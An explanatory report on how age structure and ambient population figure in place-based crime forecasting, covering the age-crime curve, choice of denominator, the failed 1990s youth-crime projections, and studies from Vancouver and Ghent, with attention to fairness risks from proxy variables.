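# Age Structure and Ambient Population as Predictors of Crime, and the Fairness Risks

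## What age structure and ambient population measure, and why they track crime

Place-based crime prediction forecasts where and when police will record crime, usually for districts or small map cells. The models rely mainly on records of past offences, but many also use population data, such as age structure and ambient population. Age structure is the share of an area's population in each age band. Ambient population is the number of people present in an area, wherever they live, either at a given time or on average over the day. Either measure can improve a forecast, but it can also create fairness risks because it can carry information about residents' ethnicity or poverty, or about where police have patrolled before.

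When a police analyst is asked which of two districts is riskier, the answer can depend on whom the analyst counts. In a hypothetical example, District A is a city centre with few homes and many visitors, and District B is a suburb whose population falls slightly during the day.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| People present, on average | 20,000 | 5,000 |
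| Recorded assaults in a year | 200 | 80 |
| Assaults per 1,000 residents | 100 | 10 |
| Assaults per 1,000 people present | 10 | 16 |

A has two and a half times as many assaults as B. Dividing those counts by the number of residents makes A's assault rate ten times B's, but dividing them by the number of people present makes B's rate 60% higher than A's.

The count shows where most assaults happen, which is what matters for placing a handful of patrols. Of these figures, the rate per person present is the closest to personal risk. A has one assault for every 876,000 hours that people spend there, and B has one for every 547,500. The rate per resident measures how many assaults a district has for each person who lives there, which might matter for sharing out victim services. It does not give a resident's chance of being assaulted, since most of A's victims may be visitors.

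Criminologists call the people who could be victims of, or involved in, a given crime its population at risk. This population differs by offence and is the proper denominator for the crime's rate. Malleson and Andresen (2016), in *Exploring the impact of ambient population measures on London crime hotspots*, chose to study theft from the person because, unlike burglary, it requires the victim to be present. They warn that a poor denominator can produce spurious hotspots and lead to crime-reduction work in the wrong places.

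### The age–crime curve

Offending rises in the teens, peaks by early adulthood and then falls. Criminologists call this pattern the age–crime curve and have studied it since Adolphe Quetelet's work in the early nineteenth century. Sawyer (2019) charted 2018 arrest rates for violent offences for the Prison Policy Initiative, a US campaign and research group. The rate climbed steeply from ages 10–14 to a peak of 300 per 100,000 at ages 20–24, then declined steadily through the older groups.

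The encyclopedia article *Age and Crime* gives the usual explanation for the link between age and crime, which is mostly social. Teenagers have weak ties to work and family, they can gain status and excitement by breaking the law, and their legal status as juveniles shields them from some penalties. Between about 17 and 22, many find jobs and partners and start to face adult punishment. Physical ageing explains much less, because strength and stamina peak between 25 and 30 and fade slowly, while burglary and robbery typically peak in mid-adolescence and drop fast. Vandalism and car theft also skew young, but fraud and embezzlement skew older because a person needs credit or a job to commit them. Forecasts of burglary and fraud should therefore focus on different age bands.

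In the United States the teenage peak has become much less pronounced. *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024) reports that the overall male arrest rate in 2019 peaked at age 27, compared with around 18 on the traditional curve. A follow-up, *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025), puts the peak age of arrest at 32 in 2024, although the peaks for murder, robbery, rape and motor vehicle theft stayed near their historical ages. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025), which compares arrests for multiple offences from 1980 to 2019, still finds the peak in the late teens, with flatter curves for minor offences. Part of the disagreement probably comes from pooling offences, since the curve for all arrests can look quite different from the curve for robbery.

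Much of this change comes from falling teenage arrests. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), juveniles accounted for 19% of US arrests in 1980 and roughly 7% in 2024. Some of that fall reflects enforcement. New targets in 2008 steered police in England and Wales away from bringing juveniles into the justice system, and first-time entries fell by almost 90% between 2007 and 2019. Oberwittler and Svensson (2025), in *The International Youth Crime Drop*, think a change in behaviour alone is very unlikely to explain a fall that large. But a good part of the decline looks real, because surveys that ask young people about their own offending, and so don't rely on police records, also show drops of 35 to 40% in the United States and Sweden between the 1990s and 2015.

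A curve for a single year also mixes generations. People who were 30 in 2023 were 15 in 2008, when teenagers offended more, and nobody yet knows how today's 15-year-olds will behave at 30. Studies that follow the same people over time find the more familiar peak in adolescence. In one Chicago study that Oberwittler and Svensson review, adolescents born in 1995 were about half as likely to be arrested as those born 15 years earlier, yet arrests in both groups peaked in late adolescence. So young people still tend to offend more than they will later in life, but the gap between them and today's middle-aged adults has narrowed. A model trained on 1990s data will probably overstate the weight of "share aged 15 to 24" now. That weight may not apply in other countries either. *International and historical variation in the age-crime curve* finds that curves outside the United States mostly peak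 after adolescence and spread more widely across adult ages.

### From a person's age to an area's age structure

The age–crime curve describes people only on average. Individuals follow very different paths, as the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violent offending rates tend to peak in late adolescence or early adulthood* points out. A place-based model usually has no data on individual ages, only on the population of an area: for example, that 20% of a district's residents are between 15 and 24.

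A district's expected number of offenders per head is the average of its age bands' offending rates, weighted by each band's share of the population. Suppose that young adults offend at 300 per 100,000 and everybody else at 100. A district where 10% of residents are young adults then has an expected rate of 120, and one where 20% are young adults has an expected rate of 140. Doubling the young share raises the expected rate by about 17%. This effect is real but modest, and it concerns where offenders live. Crime records give the location of the offence, which may be several miles away.

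Drawing conclusions about individuals from data about areas is riskier than the reverse. A relation between area averages may not hold between individuals, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. If districts with many young residents have more theft, the young residents may be the thieves. They may equally be students whose laptops attract thieves from elsewhere, or they may live in cheap flats near a station where theft is common for unrelated reasons. The area data fit all three explanations. National figures present the same problem. *Demography is Not Destiny*, a draft book chapter, finds that the share of Americans aged 15 to 24 tracked the homicide rate from 1946 to 2024 (a correlation of 0.64) but had almost no correlation (0.01) with that age group's share of murder arrests.

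A high crime forecast for a district with a young population therefore doesn't show whether any particular young person there is likely to offend, and an officer who treats it as grounds for suspicion commits the ecological fallacy.

### Why the people present matter

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, explains crime through the patterns of everyday life. A predatory crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian to prevent it. A guardian can be a police officer, but is more often a neighbour, a shopkeeper or a passer-by.

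Age structure mainly affects the number of potential offenders and, to some extent, young victims. Ambient population affects the supply of offenders, targets and guardians, so its effect is harder to predict. A crowded platform gives a pickpocket hundreds of targets and good cover, but the same crowd contains witnesses who might deter a robber. Burglary can rise when fewer people are present, because a suburb whose residents have left for work has plenty of targets and few guardians. There is no reason to expect one coefficient for the number of people present to suit all offences or all hours.

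Some places have more crime than the number of people there would explain. Criminologists distinguish crime generators, such as shopping centres and transport hubs, which draw large numbers of people for ordinary reasons, from crime attractors, which draw offenders because they are known to offer good opportunities for crime. The number of people present should account for much of the crime at a generator, while an attractor is more likely to have a high crime rate per person present.

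A census of homes misses most of this movement. Malleson and Andresen matched 3,558 thefts from the person in London in May 2013 to small census areas. The areas averaged fewer than one theft each, but one had 89. Resident population, which averaged 1,691 per area with a standard deviation of 264, varies too little to explain that concentration. The workday population, a census measure based on where people work, varied far more, with an average of 931 and a standard deviation of 4,216.

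Ambient measures have their own limits. LandScan, a global database widely used to measure ambient population, estimates the average population over 24 hours in one-kilometre squares, so it doesn't show how the population differs between noon and midnight. The workday population leaves out shoppers and tourists. The mobile phone data in the London study recorded how often devices contacted the network, which only roughly indicates how many people were present.

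Ambient counts also seldom include ages, while resident counts usually do. Forecasters who want both variables therefore tend to combine the ages of an area's residents with the number of people present. In a nightlife district these can be almost entirely different people. The census may show an ageing population where several thousand twenty-year-olds are out at one in the morning.

### Three ways population enters a model

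Analysts can use population as a denominator, dividing the crime count by it and then mapping or modelling the rate. This is simple, but it works badly where populations are small. Osgood (2000), in *Poisson-Based Regression Analysis of Aggregate Crime Rates*, calculated that if the true rate is 500 crimes per 100,000 people, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of 71 in a population of 10,000, and of 500 in a population of 200. Osgood's data covered juvenile robbery arrests over five years in 264 rural and small-town US counties. One county with 289 young people had the seventh-highest rate because of just two arrests. City centres with few homes have the same problem when the denominator is the number of residents.

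Dividing also assumes that crime grows in exact proportion to population. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, tested this on cities and other local areas in 12 countries by fitting the relation

crime ∝ N^β

where N is the resident population. The rate per head is then proportional to N^(β−1), so population drops out only if β equals one. For theft, β was above one in 9 of the 11 countries with data, with estimates from 1.10 to 1.67. For burglary, Oliveira could not reject proportionality in 7 of 10. Rankings by rate per head and rankings that allow for the curve disagreed on about half of the ten most dangerous cities. Some of the excess for theft may itself come from counting residents, since large cities draw in more outsiders, though Oliveira did not test that.

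**As an offset.** Here the model predicts the count and takes population as a known scale factor. Osgood recommends Poisson-based regression, a family of methods for counts of events. With λ for the expected number of crimes, n for the population at risk and x₁, x₂ and so on for the other variables, the model is

ln λ = ln n + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The term ln n is the offset, and its coefficient is fixed at one. Taking exponentials gives λ = n × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + …), so the other variables explain the rate per head while the output remains a count. The method also gives less weight to extreme rates from tiny populations, because such rates vary more by chance. Crime counts usually vary more than the plain Poisson model allows, and Osgood used the negative binomial, a variant that allows for the extra variation.

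The offset still assumes that the expected count is proportional to the population, n, and the analyst has to choose which population to use. Osgood used the number of people aged 10 to 17 because only they could be counted in juvenile arrests. That choice built age structure into the model through the denominator, before any explanatory variable was added.

The analyst can instead treat population as an ordinary input and estimate the coefficient on ln n from the data. Osgood did this too and got 1.718. A coefficient of one would mean that the rate per head doesn't change with population, so 1.718 means that doubling the youth population was associated with a rate per head about 64% higher (2^0.718 ≈ 1.645). Machine-learning models generally use population this way, as one column among many.

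Estimating the coefficient freely has a drawback, which the two invented districts show. When the model uses the number of people present, the coefficient is about +0.66, so assaults rise with the number of people, but less than proportionally. When it uses the number of residents instead, the coefficient is about −0.66. Two data points prove nothing about assault, but the coefficient is clearly negative because the district with more residents is not the city centre. A freely estimated coefficient also picks up the effects of anything correlated with its variable, whether that variable is the number of people or the share of young residents.

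### Proxies, records and errors

A variable is a proxy for a protected characteristic if it carries information about that characteristic when the model does not include it directly. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or religion, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Whether age counts depends on the country and the setting. If one ethnic group in a city is younger than the rest and lives in a few districts, a district's age structure can help predict its ethnic make-up, even if the model does not include ethnicity.

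Recorded crime is crime that someone reported to the police, or that the police found, and that then entered police records. Place-based models are trained on these records and forecast future ones, so any gap between recorded and actual crime carries over into their forecasts. Person-based prediction scores a named individual's chance of offending, being rearrested or becoming a victim. It uses age as a fact about that individual, so the ecological fallacy is less of a concern than whether it is fair to count someone's age against them.

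Both kinds of prediction make two sorts of error. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the predicted event that the model flagged. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the event that it missed. Suppose a model covers 100 map cells for one night, police record an assault in 10 of them, and the model flags 15 cells, including 6 of those 10. It missed 4 of the 10, a false negative rate of 40%, and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 90, a false positive rate of 10%. Of its 15 flags, 9 were wrong, or 60%, but quoting that figure as the false positive rate is a mistake because it is a share of the flagged cells, not of the 90 cells without a recorded assault.

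## United States: forecasting crime from the share of young people

A country's crime rate is a weighted average, just as a district's is. If s_a is the share of the population in age band a, and r_a is the number of crimes per 1,000 people that this band commits in a year, the total rate is

C = Σ s_a × r_a

where the sum runs over all the age bands. A forecast from age structure takes the future shares from population projections and assumes that each band's own rate will stay roughly where it is.

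Suppose people aged 15 to 24 commit 20 crimes per 1,000 and everyone else commits 5. If young people make up 14% of the population, the overall rate is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 5 = 7.1 per 1,000. If their share rises to 19%, the rate is 0.19 × 20 + 0.81 × 5 = 7.85, or about 11% higher. Spread over 15 years, that increase is under 1% a year, which would be hard to spot in crime figures that often change by several per cent from year to year.

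Changes in the rates can affect the total far more than changes in the young share. If the young share stays at 14% but young people's rate halves to 10, the total falls by 20%, to 5.7. The formula also limits how much age structure can raise crime through the supply of offenders. The total can never rise by a larger proportion than the young share does, and it would rise by that much only if young people committed every crime.

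Estimates from real data are about as small as the example suggests. Levitt (1999), in *The limited role of changing age structure in explaining aggregate crime rates*, found that even the baby boom shifted US crime rates by no more than 1% a year. Levitt expected age changes between 1995 and 2010 to lower crime slightly, and argued that forecasters who worried about extra teenagers had ignored offsetting falls among adults. Brown and Males (2011), in *Does Age or Poverty Level Best Predict Criminal Arrest and Homicide Rates?*, object that Levitt assumed a stable gap between young and old arrest rates, although crime among older adults had risen a lot over the previous 35 years. This is a fair objection to using the estimate for long-range forecasts, but it gives no reason to think that age structure alone has a large effect.

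### Age structure and crime in the American states, 1971–1988

In the 1980s several criminologists predicted that crime would fall because the age groups with the most arrests were shrinking. One pair expected property crime to drop by about 9% between 1984 and 1990. Instead, recorded crime per head rose in every year from 1985 to 1988, while the share of Americans aged 15 to 24 shrank by 2 to 3% a year. Marvell and Moody (1990) tried to explain why the predictions were wrong in *Age Structure and Crime Rates*.

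The study used data for 49 states, leaving out Illinois because Chicago police had undercounted crime. It related yearly percentage changes in seven kinds of recorded crime to yearly percentage changes in the population shares of seven age groups. A separate term for each year accounted for anything that changed crime in all states at once, such as a national change in how often victims report. The age coefficients are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in crime associated with a 1% change in an age group's share.

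Age structure did matter. Every offence except homicide had at least two age groups with significant effects, and the significant elasticities were typically between 0.5 and 1. But these groups tended to be older and more spread out than one would expect from arrest figures. For burglary, the population shares aged 15 to 17 and 25 to 34 had positive effects, but the share aged 18 to 24 had no detectable effect. Marvell and Moody suspect that the older peak partly reflects who gets burgled, since people in their late twenties and early thirties start to own things worth stealing. When they replaced the seven age groups with the usual single variable, the share aged 15 to 24, it was far from significant for every offence except robbery and larceny.

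They then compared the actual change in each crime rate with the changes that the age terms and the year terms implied.

| Offence, 1971–1988 | Actual change | Implied by age structure | Implied by year effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −9% | +59% | −40% |
| Rape | +100% | +108% | −22% |
| Assault | +92% | +27% | +23% |
| Robbery | +27% | +53% | +114% |
| Burglary | +19% | +2% | +74% |
| Larceny | +47% | −47% | +196% |
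| Vehicle theft | +15% | −40% | +229% |

The columns do not add up, partly because the model also includes a term that pulls each state back towards its longer-run level. The change predicted from age structure is close to the actual change only for rape, and Marvell and Moody think that may be chance. The age estimates are also fragile. The −40% for vehicle theft would be about −3% without a negative coefficient for people aged 35 to 44, which they call probably an anomaly. The year effects reflect large national forces that the model could not identify, so nobody could have included them in a forecast.

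Earlier research was just as inconclusive. In the 65 studies that the 1990 paper tallies, only 25% of tests found a significant positive effect of age structure. The share was 52% in studies that followed one place over time and 14% in studies that compared places. The second figure is probably low because states differ too little in age structure for a comparison to reveal much. Districts within a city differ more, so a place-based model has more variation to learn from, but also more local differences that can be mistaken for an age effect.

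Marvell and Moody's journal article *Age structure and crime rates* (1991) extended the review to 90 studies, and again only a small minority consistently found significant relationships. They argued that arrest data probably exaggerate the link because young offenders are easier to catch and more often offend in groups, so one crime can lead to several arrests of young people. They did not rule out a real effect, but concluded that forecasts based on demographic trends were unlikely to help.

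### The youth crime wave of the 1990s

Few people took that advice, because youth violence was rising fast and the number of teenagers was about to grow. *The Enduring Effects of Cohort Characteristics on Age-Specific Homicide Rates, 1960-1995* (O'Brien, Stockard and Isaacson, 1999) reports that the homicide rate for people aged 14 to 17 tripled from 6.2 per 100,000 in 1984 to 19.1 in 1994. Over the same period, the rate rose from 15.3 to 25.3 for people aged 18 to 24 and fell from 6.3 to 4.7 for those aged 25 and over.

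James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, briefed Attorney General Janet Reno on juvenile violence in August 1995 and turned the briefing into a report for the Justice Department, *Trends in Juvenile Violence* (Fox, 1996). He concluded that growth in the juvenile population over the next decade would dramatically increase juvenile violence. To make this projection, he applied the high rates of the late 1980s and early 1990s to a larger number of teenagers.

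John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, made the forecast famous. The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020) traces the word "superpredator" to his magazine cover story of November 1995. The forecast relied on a study of Philadelphia boys in which 6% of the group committed more than half of its serious crimes. City Journal's *Don't Drop Your Guard Yet* reported the argument that there would be 500,000 more teenage males within five years, and that 6% of them would add 30,000 "hard-core predators" by 2000. City Journal's *My Black Crime Problem, and Ours* applied the same 6% to a projected increase of 4.5 million males aged 17 or under, which gave 270,000 more predators by 2010. It also broke the growth down by race, projecting 8% more white boys and 26% more Black boys.

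Critics raised good objections at the time. Franklin Zimring, a legal scholar, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons* that the Philadelphia 6% were boys with five or more police contacts for any cause, many of whom had done nothing violent. The 4.5 million also included babies and small children. And the calculation gave a number of people, but the crime rate per head depends on young people's share of the population, and the whole population was growing. Michael Tonry, a law professor, made nearly this point to Time, conceding that a slightly larger high-risk group would have some effect but not an "apocalyptic" one.

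*Demography is Not Destiny* recounts that US homicide then went through its largest sustained fall in 75 years, while the youth population was growing. Demographic forecasts had already failed in the other direction, when crime rose as the young share of the population shrank. Forecasters still kept using the method. Brown and Males describe a 2003 projection by Fox and Alex Piquero of homicides by people aged 14 to 24, which was more than 2,000 too high within four years. They add that predictions of a growing youth population had helped to justify harsher penalties for young offenders, which remained after the predictions had failed.

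### Why the rates moved

These forecasts treated r_a in the formula as a constant. Criminologists distinguish two reasons why it changes. A period effect raises or lowers offending for people of many ages at once, as a drug epidemic might. A cohort effect raises or lowers offending among people born in the same years and persists as they age. The two effects are hard to separate from each other and from the effect of age because a person's birth year is the current year minus their age, so researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data.

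The economist Richard Easterlin argued that members of unusually large generations face crowded schools and job markets throughout their lives. If this leads them to offend more, a larger share of young people also raises the rate at which young people offend. This cohort effect would make age structure more important than the formula implies. O'Brien and colleagues studied generations born between 1915 and 1979 and found higher homicide arrest rates in relatively large generations and in those with more births to unmarried mothers. Levitt studied crime in general and found no evidence that offending per head rises with the size of a generation, according to the official summary of the article.

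The surge of the late 1980s also fits the idea poorly. Between 1985 and 1994, the overrepresentation of people aged 15 to 24 among murder arrests grew by nearly 68% while their share of the population fell, according to *Demography is Not Destiny*. As they got older, the teenagers of those years had arrest rates for violence similar to those of other generations, which points to a period effect. The usual explanation is crack cocaine and the guns that came with it. *Are We Digging in the Wrong Place?*, which uses economic and social trends to estimate period effects for 1980 to 2015, also attributes the crack-era rise mostly to the period. But it finds a large cohort effect later, with criminal activity dropping rapidly among people born after 1985.

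California has some of the best evidence on that later drop. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) analysed arrests for violent felonies. Police have less discretion over these crimes than over minor offences, and the state's criminal justice reforms had not directly targeted them. The arrest rate for people aged 18 to 22 fell from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019, while the rate for adults in their late thirties and older rose. People born in 1993 or later had rates 20 to 25% below those of earlier generations.

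The change removed the age effect that a forecaster would have relied on. In 2009, people aged 18 to 22 made up 14.9% of Californians between 18 and 52 and 27% of that group's violent felony arrests, so their rate was about 1.8 times the average. By 2019 they made up 15.9% of the group and slightly under 16% of the arrests, so their rate had become average. By the composition formula, a further rise in their share would have left the total unchanged, but a model fitted to the 2009 data would have predicted an increase.

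Juvenile arrests fell even further. PPIC cites federal figures showing a national drop of 84% between 1996, the year of Fox's report, and 2020. The pandemic probably exaggerates that drop, but juveniles' share of all arrests was still low in 2024.

The sociologist Robert Sampson tested how such a shift affects a prediction model, using the Chicago children whose halved arrest rates were discussed with the age–crime curve. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, Sampson (2026) trained risk tools on children born in the 1980s, with predictors such as family poverty, self-control and sex, and applied them to children born in the mid-1990s. The tools overpredicted the younger group's chance of arrest by more than 50%. Differences in race, family background or neighbourhood disadvantage did not explain the gap between the generations. Changes in policing explain some of it, since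 drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020 and disorder arrests almost vanished.

These tools were person-based, but an outdated place-based model has the same problem, and its error would probably be larger for some groups than others. Sampson found overprediction within every racial group, but arrests fell most steeply among the most disadvantaged children, particularly poor Black youth. An outdated model may therefore overstate risk most in the districts where they live.

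### Cities where a younger population goes with less homicide

Even within a single year, the share of young people can have opposite effects on crime in different places. McCall, Land and colleagues (2013), in *The Age Structure-Crime Rate Relationship*, studied homicide in more than 800 US cities in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. They estimated how the logarithm of a city's homicide rate varied with the percentage of residents aged 15 to 29, controlling for factors such as deprivation, unemployment, segregation and population size. Across all cities, a larger share of residents in this age group went with slightly less homicide.

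They explained this by differences in young people's ties to school, work and the military. They called 16- to 19-year-olds "disengaged" if they had none of the three. They then repeated the analysis separately for cities with above-average disengagement and below-average college enrolment, and for cities with the reverse.

| Coefficient on percentage aged 15–29 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
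| All cities | −0.016 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| More disengaged youth, fewer students | +0.060 | +0.069 | +0.039 |
| Fewer disengaged youth, more students | −0.020 | −0.022 | −0.012 |

In 1990, a share of young people five percentage points higher was associated with a homicide rate about 41% higher in the first subset (e^(5 × 0.069) ≈ 1.41) and about 10% lower in the second.

The negative coefficient for all cities probably comes from the college towns, since a very high young share in the pooled data mostly indicates a university. In 2000, the young share had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points among the student cities and only 2.7 among the disengaged ones, so most of the variation in the pooled data comes from the student cities. In the student cities, 30% of residents were aged 15 to 29, compared with 22% in the disengaged cities, and the average homicide rate was 3.5 per 100,000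 people, compared with 9.1.

Composition alone also cannot explain the full size of the positive coefficient. In the disengaged cities of 1990, the share of young people averaged 23.6%. Adding five percentage points would increase that share by about 21%, so composition alone could raise the homicide rate by at most about 21%. The estimated increase was 41%, and even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is about 25%. McCall and colleagues suggest that widespread disengagement reflects a community's weaker ability to regulate behaviour among residents of any age. They warn against applying the result to individual young people, which would again be the ecological fallacy.

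The 2000 estimates are the weakest, and neither subset's coefficient remained statistically significant with controls for three regions instead of the South alone. The study covers only homicide in whole cities and leaves open whether the pattern holds for neighbourhoods. The same caution seems likely to apply there, since a student district and a poor district can both have 30% of their residents in their late teens and twenties but have little else in common.

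### What one coefficient for "percent young" leaves out

A simple model that includes the share of young people estimates one coefficient for it and applies that coefficient to every district and future year. If most of the young districts in the training data are student areas, the coefficient may be low or negative, and the model will understate risk in poor districts with many young people. If most of them are poor, the model will overstate risk in student areas, and police who rely on it will send patrols where there is little risk.

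The share of young people may partly reflect poverty. Brown and Males compared age and poverty as predictors of arrest and homicide across age and ethnic groups in California in 2006, and found that poverty was the significantly stronger predictor. Americans aged 15 to 24 were two to three times as likely as those aged 45 to 64 to live below the poverty line. The analysis is preliminary and uses group averages, so it can't show how much of the age–crime curve is due to income.

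An analyst can let the effect vary by adding an interaction term. With y for the young share and d for the share of young people outside school, work and the military, the model becomes

ln λ = … + β₁y + β₂d + β₃(y × d)

and the effect of one more point of y is β₁ + β₃d, which can be negative where d is low and positive where it is high. Many machine-learning methods can find such a pattern unaided, but only if the data include d or something close to it. The remedy has a price in fairness. Disengagement is closely tied to poverty, and often to ethnicity, so the variable that corrects the forecast for students may also tell the model more about protected characteristics than the age share did.

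Changes over time need a different remedy. A period effect that changes crime by the same proportion in every district makes the predicted counts wrong but does not change the districts' ranking, so a department that only wants to know its ten riskiest districts may not notice. A fall in offending among the young, like the one in California, changes the ranking too, because it removes the reason for placing young districts above older ones. Refitting the model on recent years helps, and so does testing it on years later than any it was trained on. Developers should report the errors from that test separately for student districts and for poor districts with the same young share, because overestimates in one group can cancel out underestimates in the other when the two are averaged.

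## Vancouver and Ghent: counting the people present instead of the residents

The age shares in these studies are shares of residents, and most published crime rates are also calculated per resident. In 1965 the sociologist Sarah Boggs argued that each type of crime needs a denominator based on its targets. Central business districts, for instance, have few residents but plenty of shop displays, parked cars and people on the streets.

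Motoyama, Rubenstein and Hartjens (1980), in *Urban Crime Patterns*, describe how Boggs used St. Louis police records to calculate a rate for each of 12 major types of crime in each of the city's 128 census tracts. According to Johnson, Andresen and Malleson (2021), in *Cell towers and the ambient population*, her rates per target for homicide and aggravated assault, for rape and for daytime burglary of homes correlated closely with ordinary rates per resident. For grand larceny and for burglary of non-residential buildings the correlation was negative, so tracts with high rates per resident tended to have low rates per target.

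Cities' rankings can also change with the denominator. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1976 comparison of vehicle theft in large American cities. New York ranked quite low with 12 thefts per 1,000 residents, but first with 53 thefts per 1,000 vehicles. By those figures, the city had fewer than one vehicle for every four residents.

### Estimating how many people are present

People who move around all day are harder to count than vehicles or homes, so analysts estimate their number by either spreading a known total over small areas or scaling up a partial count.

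LandScan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States produces, spreads a census total. If a census zone has P people and each grid cell i in it has a weight w_i, the cell's estimated population is

P_i = P × w_i / Σ w_j

where the sum runs over all the cells in the zone. Lebakula, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LandScan Global 30 Arcsecond Annual Global Gridded Population Datasets*, explain that the weights come from data such as building footprints and points of interest, with a separate model for each country and manual corrections by experts. Because LandScan averages over 24 hours, a business district that holds 24,000 people for eight hours and nobody for the other sixteen should get about 8,000, a number that may never actually be there.

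No true counts exist for single cells, so the laboratory can't say exactly how accurate LandScan is at that level. The laboratory also advises against comparing one cell between years, because the inputs and methods have changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *LandScan Mosaic Annual Global Ambient Population Time Series* (2026) has much smaller cells, about 90 metres across at the equator, but still gives only one ambient figure per year.

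Phone networks can provide hourly counts. *Estimating hourly population flows in the Netherlands*, from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), distinguishes two kinds of network data. Billing records cover only active use, such as calls, while signalling data also include passive events such as location updates. A count from billing records therefore misses phones that people carry but don't use.

An operator sees only its own customers, so analysts divide the number of devices by the operator's market share. If the share is 40% nationally and the network detects 400 devices in a district, the estimate is 1,000 people. But if the operator's share in that district is 25%, the true figure is 1,600, and any crime rate based on the estimate is 60% too high. *A strategy for the matching of mobile phone signals with census data* (2019) uses counts of residents to estimate a separate share for each municipality.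 Even with the right share, the method assumes that people without a phone spend their time in the same places as everybody else.

### Vancouver: two denominators, two sets of causes

Andresen (2006), in *Crime Measures and the Spatial Analysis of Criminal Activity*, used 1996 calls to the Vancouver police about car theft, breaking and entering, and violent crime. He modelled each offence as a count, as a rate per resident and as a rate per person present (the ambient rate), using LandScan to estimate the number of people present. The models of ambient rates fitted better for the two property offences but not for violent crime. This is surprising because violent crime is the only one of the three that always requires a victim to be present.

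However, a model's fit is weak evidence about which denominator is right. A rate per resident and a rate per person present are different quantities, and a model can fit one more closely without that rate being the better measure of risk.

Johnson and colleagues studied Vancouver again, using police data for 2016 and a new way to estimate the ambient population. They took the locations of mobile network cells from OpenCellID, a database that volunteers build by letting an app record which cells their phones connect to. Operators install more cells where there are more users, so the researchers distributed the residents of the whole metropolitan area among small census areas in proportion to the number of cells in each. This is LandScan's formula with the cell count as the only weight. The method put about 800,000 people in the city, 27% more than live there, with a heavy concentration downtown.

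They then modelled the rates of five property offences in 978 areas, once per resident and once per person present. Each model started with the same 17 census variables, and they dropped the least significant ones. The choice of denominator changed which variables remained. For mischief, which is mostly vandalism, the coefficients of two remaining variables also changed sign.

| Coefficient in the final model of mischief | Rate per 1,000 residents | Rate per 1,000 people present |
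|---|---|---|
| % receiving government assistance | −0.155 | +0.370 |
| % with post-secondary education | −0.067 | +0.151 |
| % single | +0.280 | dropped |
| % Aboriginal (the census term) | dropped | +0.870 |

An area where the share of people on government assistance is ten percentage points higher has about 1.6 fewer incidents per 1,000 residents, but 3.7 more per 1,000 people present. The arithmetic allows both to be true. With R for residents and A for people present,

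crime / A = (crime / R) × (R / A)

so the ambient rate also reflects the ratio of residents to people present. That ratio is low downtown and high in places that few outsiders visit. Any census variable that is more common in those places can gain a positive coefficient when the denominator changes, even if nothing about crime has changed.

The choice between ambient and resident rates matters for fairness because the share of Indigenous residents appears in the final ambient models of both mischief and vehicle theft, but in neither of the resident models. A developer who switched to ambient rates could therefore make a model more likely to rely on ethnicity or a proxy for it.

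The reliability of these coefficients depends on the tower data, which look unreliable in small areas. In one downtown area, 732 cells translate into 29,971 people, or about 41 people per cell. An area with one recorded cell is therefore assigned 41 people, and a second cell would halve its crime rate. Census areas with so few people in them on an average day are probably rare in Vancouver. Yet for four of the five offences, the highest ambient rate in the city is exactly what 3, 5, 6 or 12 crimes would produce in a one-cell area. The average across areas is also affected. The city as a whole had about 11 thefts from vehicles per 1,000 people present, but the average of the area rates was 24. This is the same problem Osgood had with small counties.

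The errors may also be correlated with poverty. Johnson and colleagues warn that homeless and poorer people subscribe to mobile services less and may be under-represented in the data. Where they are under-represented, the denominator is too small and the calculated crime rate too high, which could account for part of the positive coefficient on government assistance. Johnson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that their measure is better than the residential population.

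Johnson and colleagues also found that areas with more men aged 15 to 24 among their residents had lower ambient rates of bicycle theft and of other theft. In a companion article on the 1996 data, however, Andresen had found young populations to be among the strongest predictors of crime. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the ages of an area's residents don't match the ages of the people present there.

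### Ghent: testing a forecast

The Vancouver studies explained past crime. Rummens, Snaphaan and colleagues (2021), in *Do Mobile Phone Data Provide a Better Denominator in Crime Rates*, also tested whether counting the people present improves a forecast. They studied Ghent, Belgium, from October to December, using 9,397,473 mobile phone data points. They compared rates of aggressive theft (roughly, robbery), battery and bicycle theft by statistical sector, the small areas Belgium uses for official statistics.

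Crime generally correlated more strongly with the ambient population than with the number of residents. For battery, the monthly correlations were 0.18 to 0.23 with residents and 0.41 to 0.46 with people present. For bicycle theft, they were 0.26 to 0.31 with residents and 0.55 to 0.60 with people present. Aggressive theft was less consistent, and in December its correlation with residents was slightly higher. In the article's second set of correlations, the ambient population keeps a clear advantage for bicycle theft, but its advantage for battery shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.03, so the case for using it is much stronger for bicycle theft than for battery.

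For the forecast, the researchers built one model with each population measure and compared the places it flagged with the crimes that followed.

| Offence | Crimes | Population in the model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive theft | 20 | Residents | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.044 |
| | | People present | 25.0% | 8.0% | 0.121 |
| Battery | 97 | Residents | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.090 |
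| | | People present | 40.2% | 10.0% | 0.160 |
| Bicycle theft | 100 | Residents | 20.0% | 10.7% | 0.139 |
| | | People present | 61.0% | 22.7% | 0.331 |

Recall is the share of crimes that the model caught, so the false negative rate is whatever remains. Precision is the share of flags that proved right. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower one. (The article prints 0.386 for the last F1, but its own recall and precision give 0.331.)

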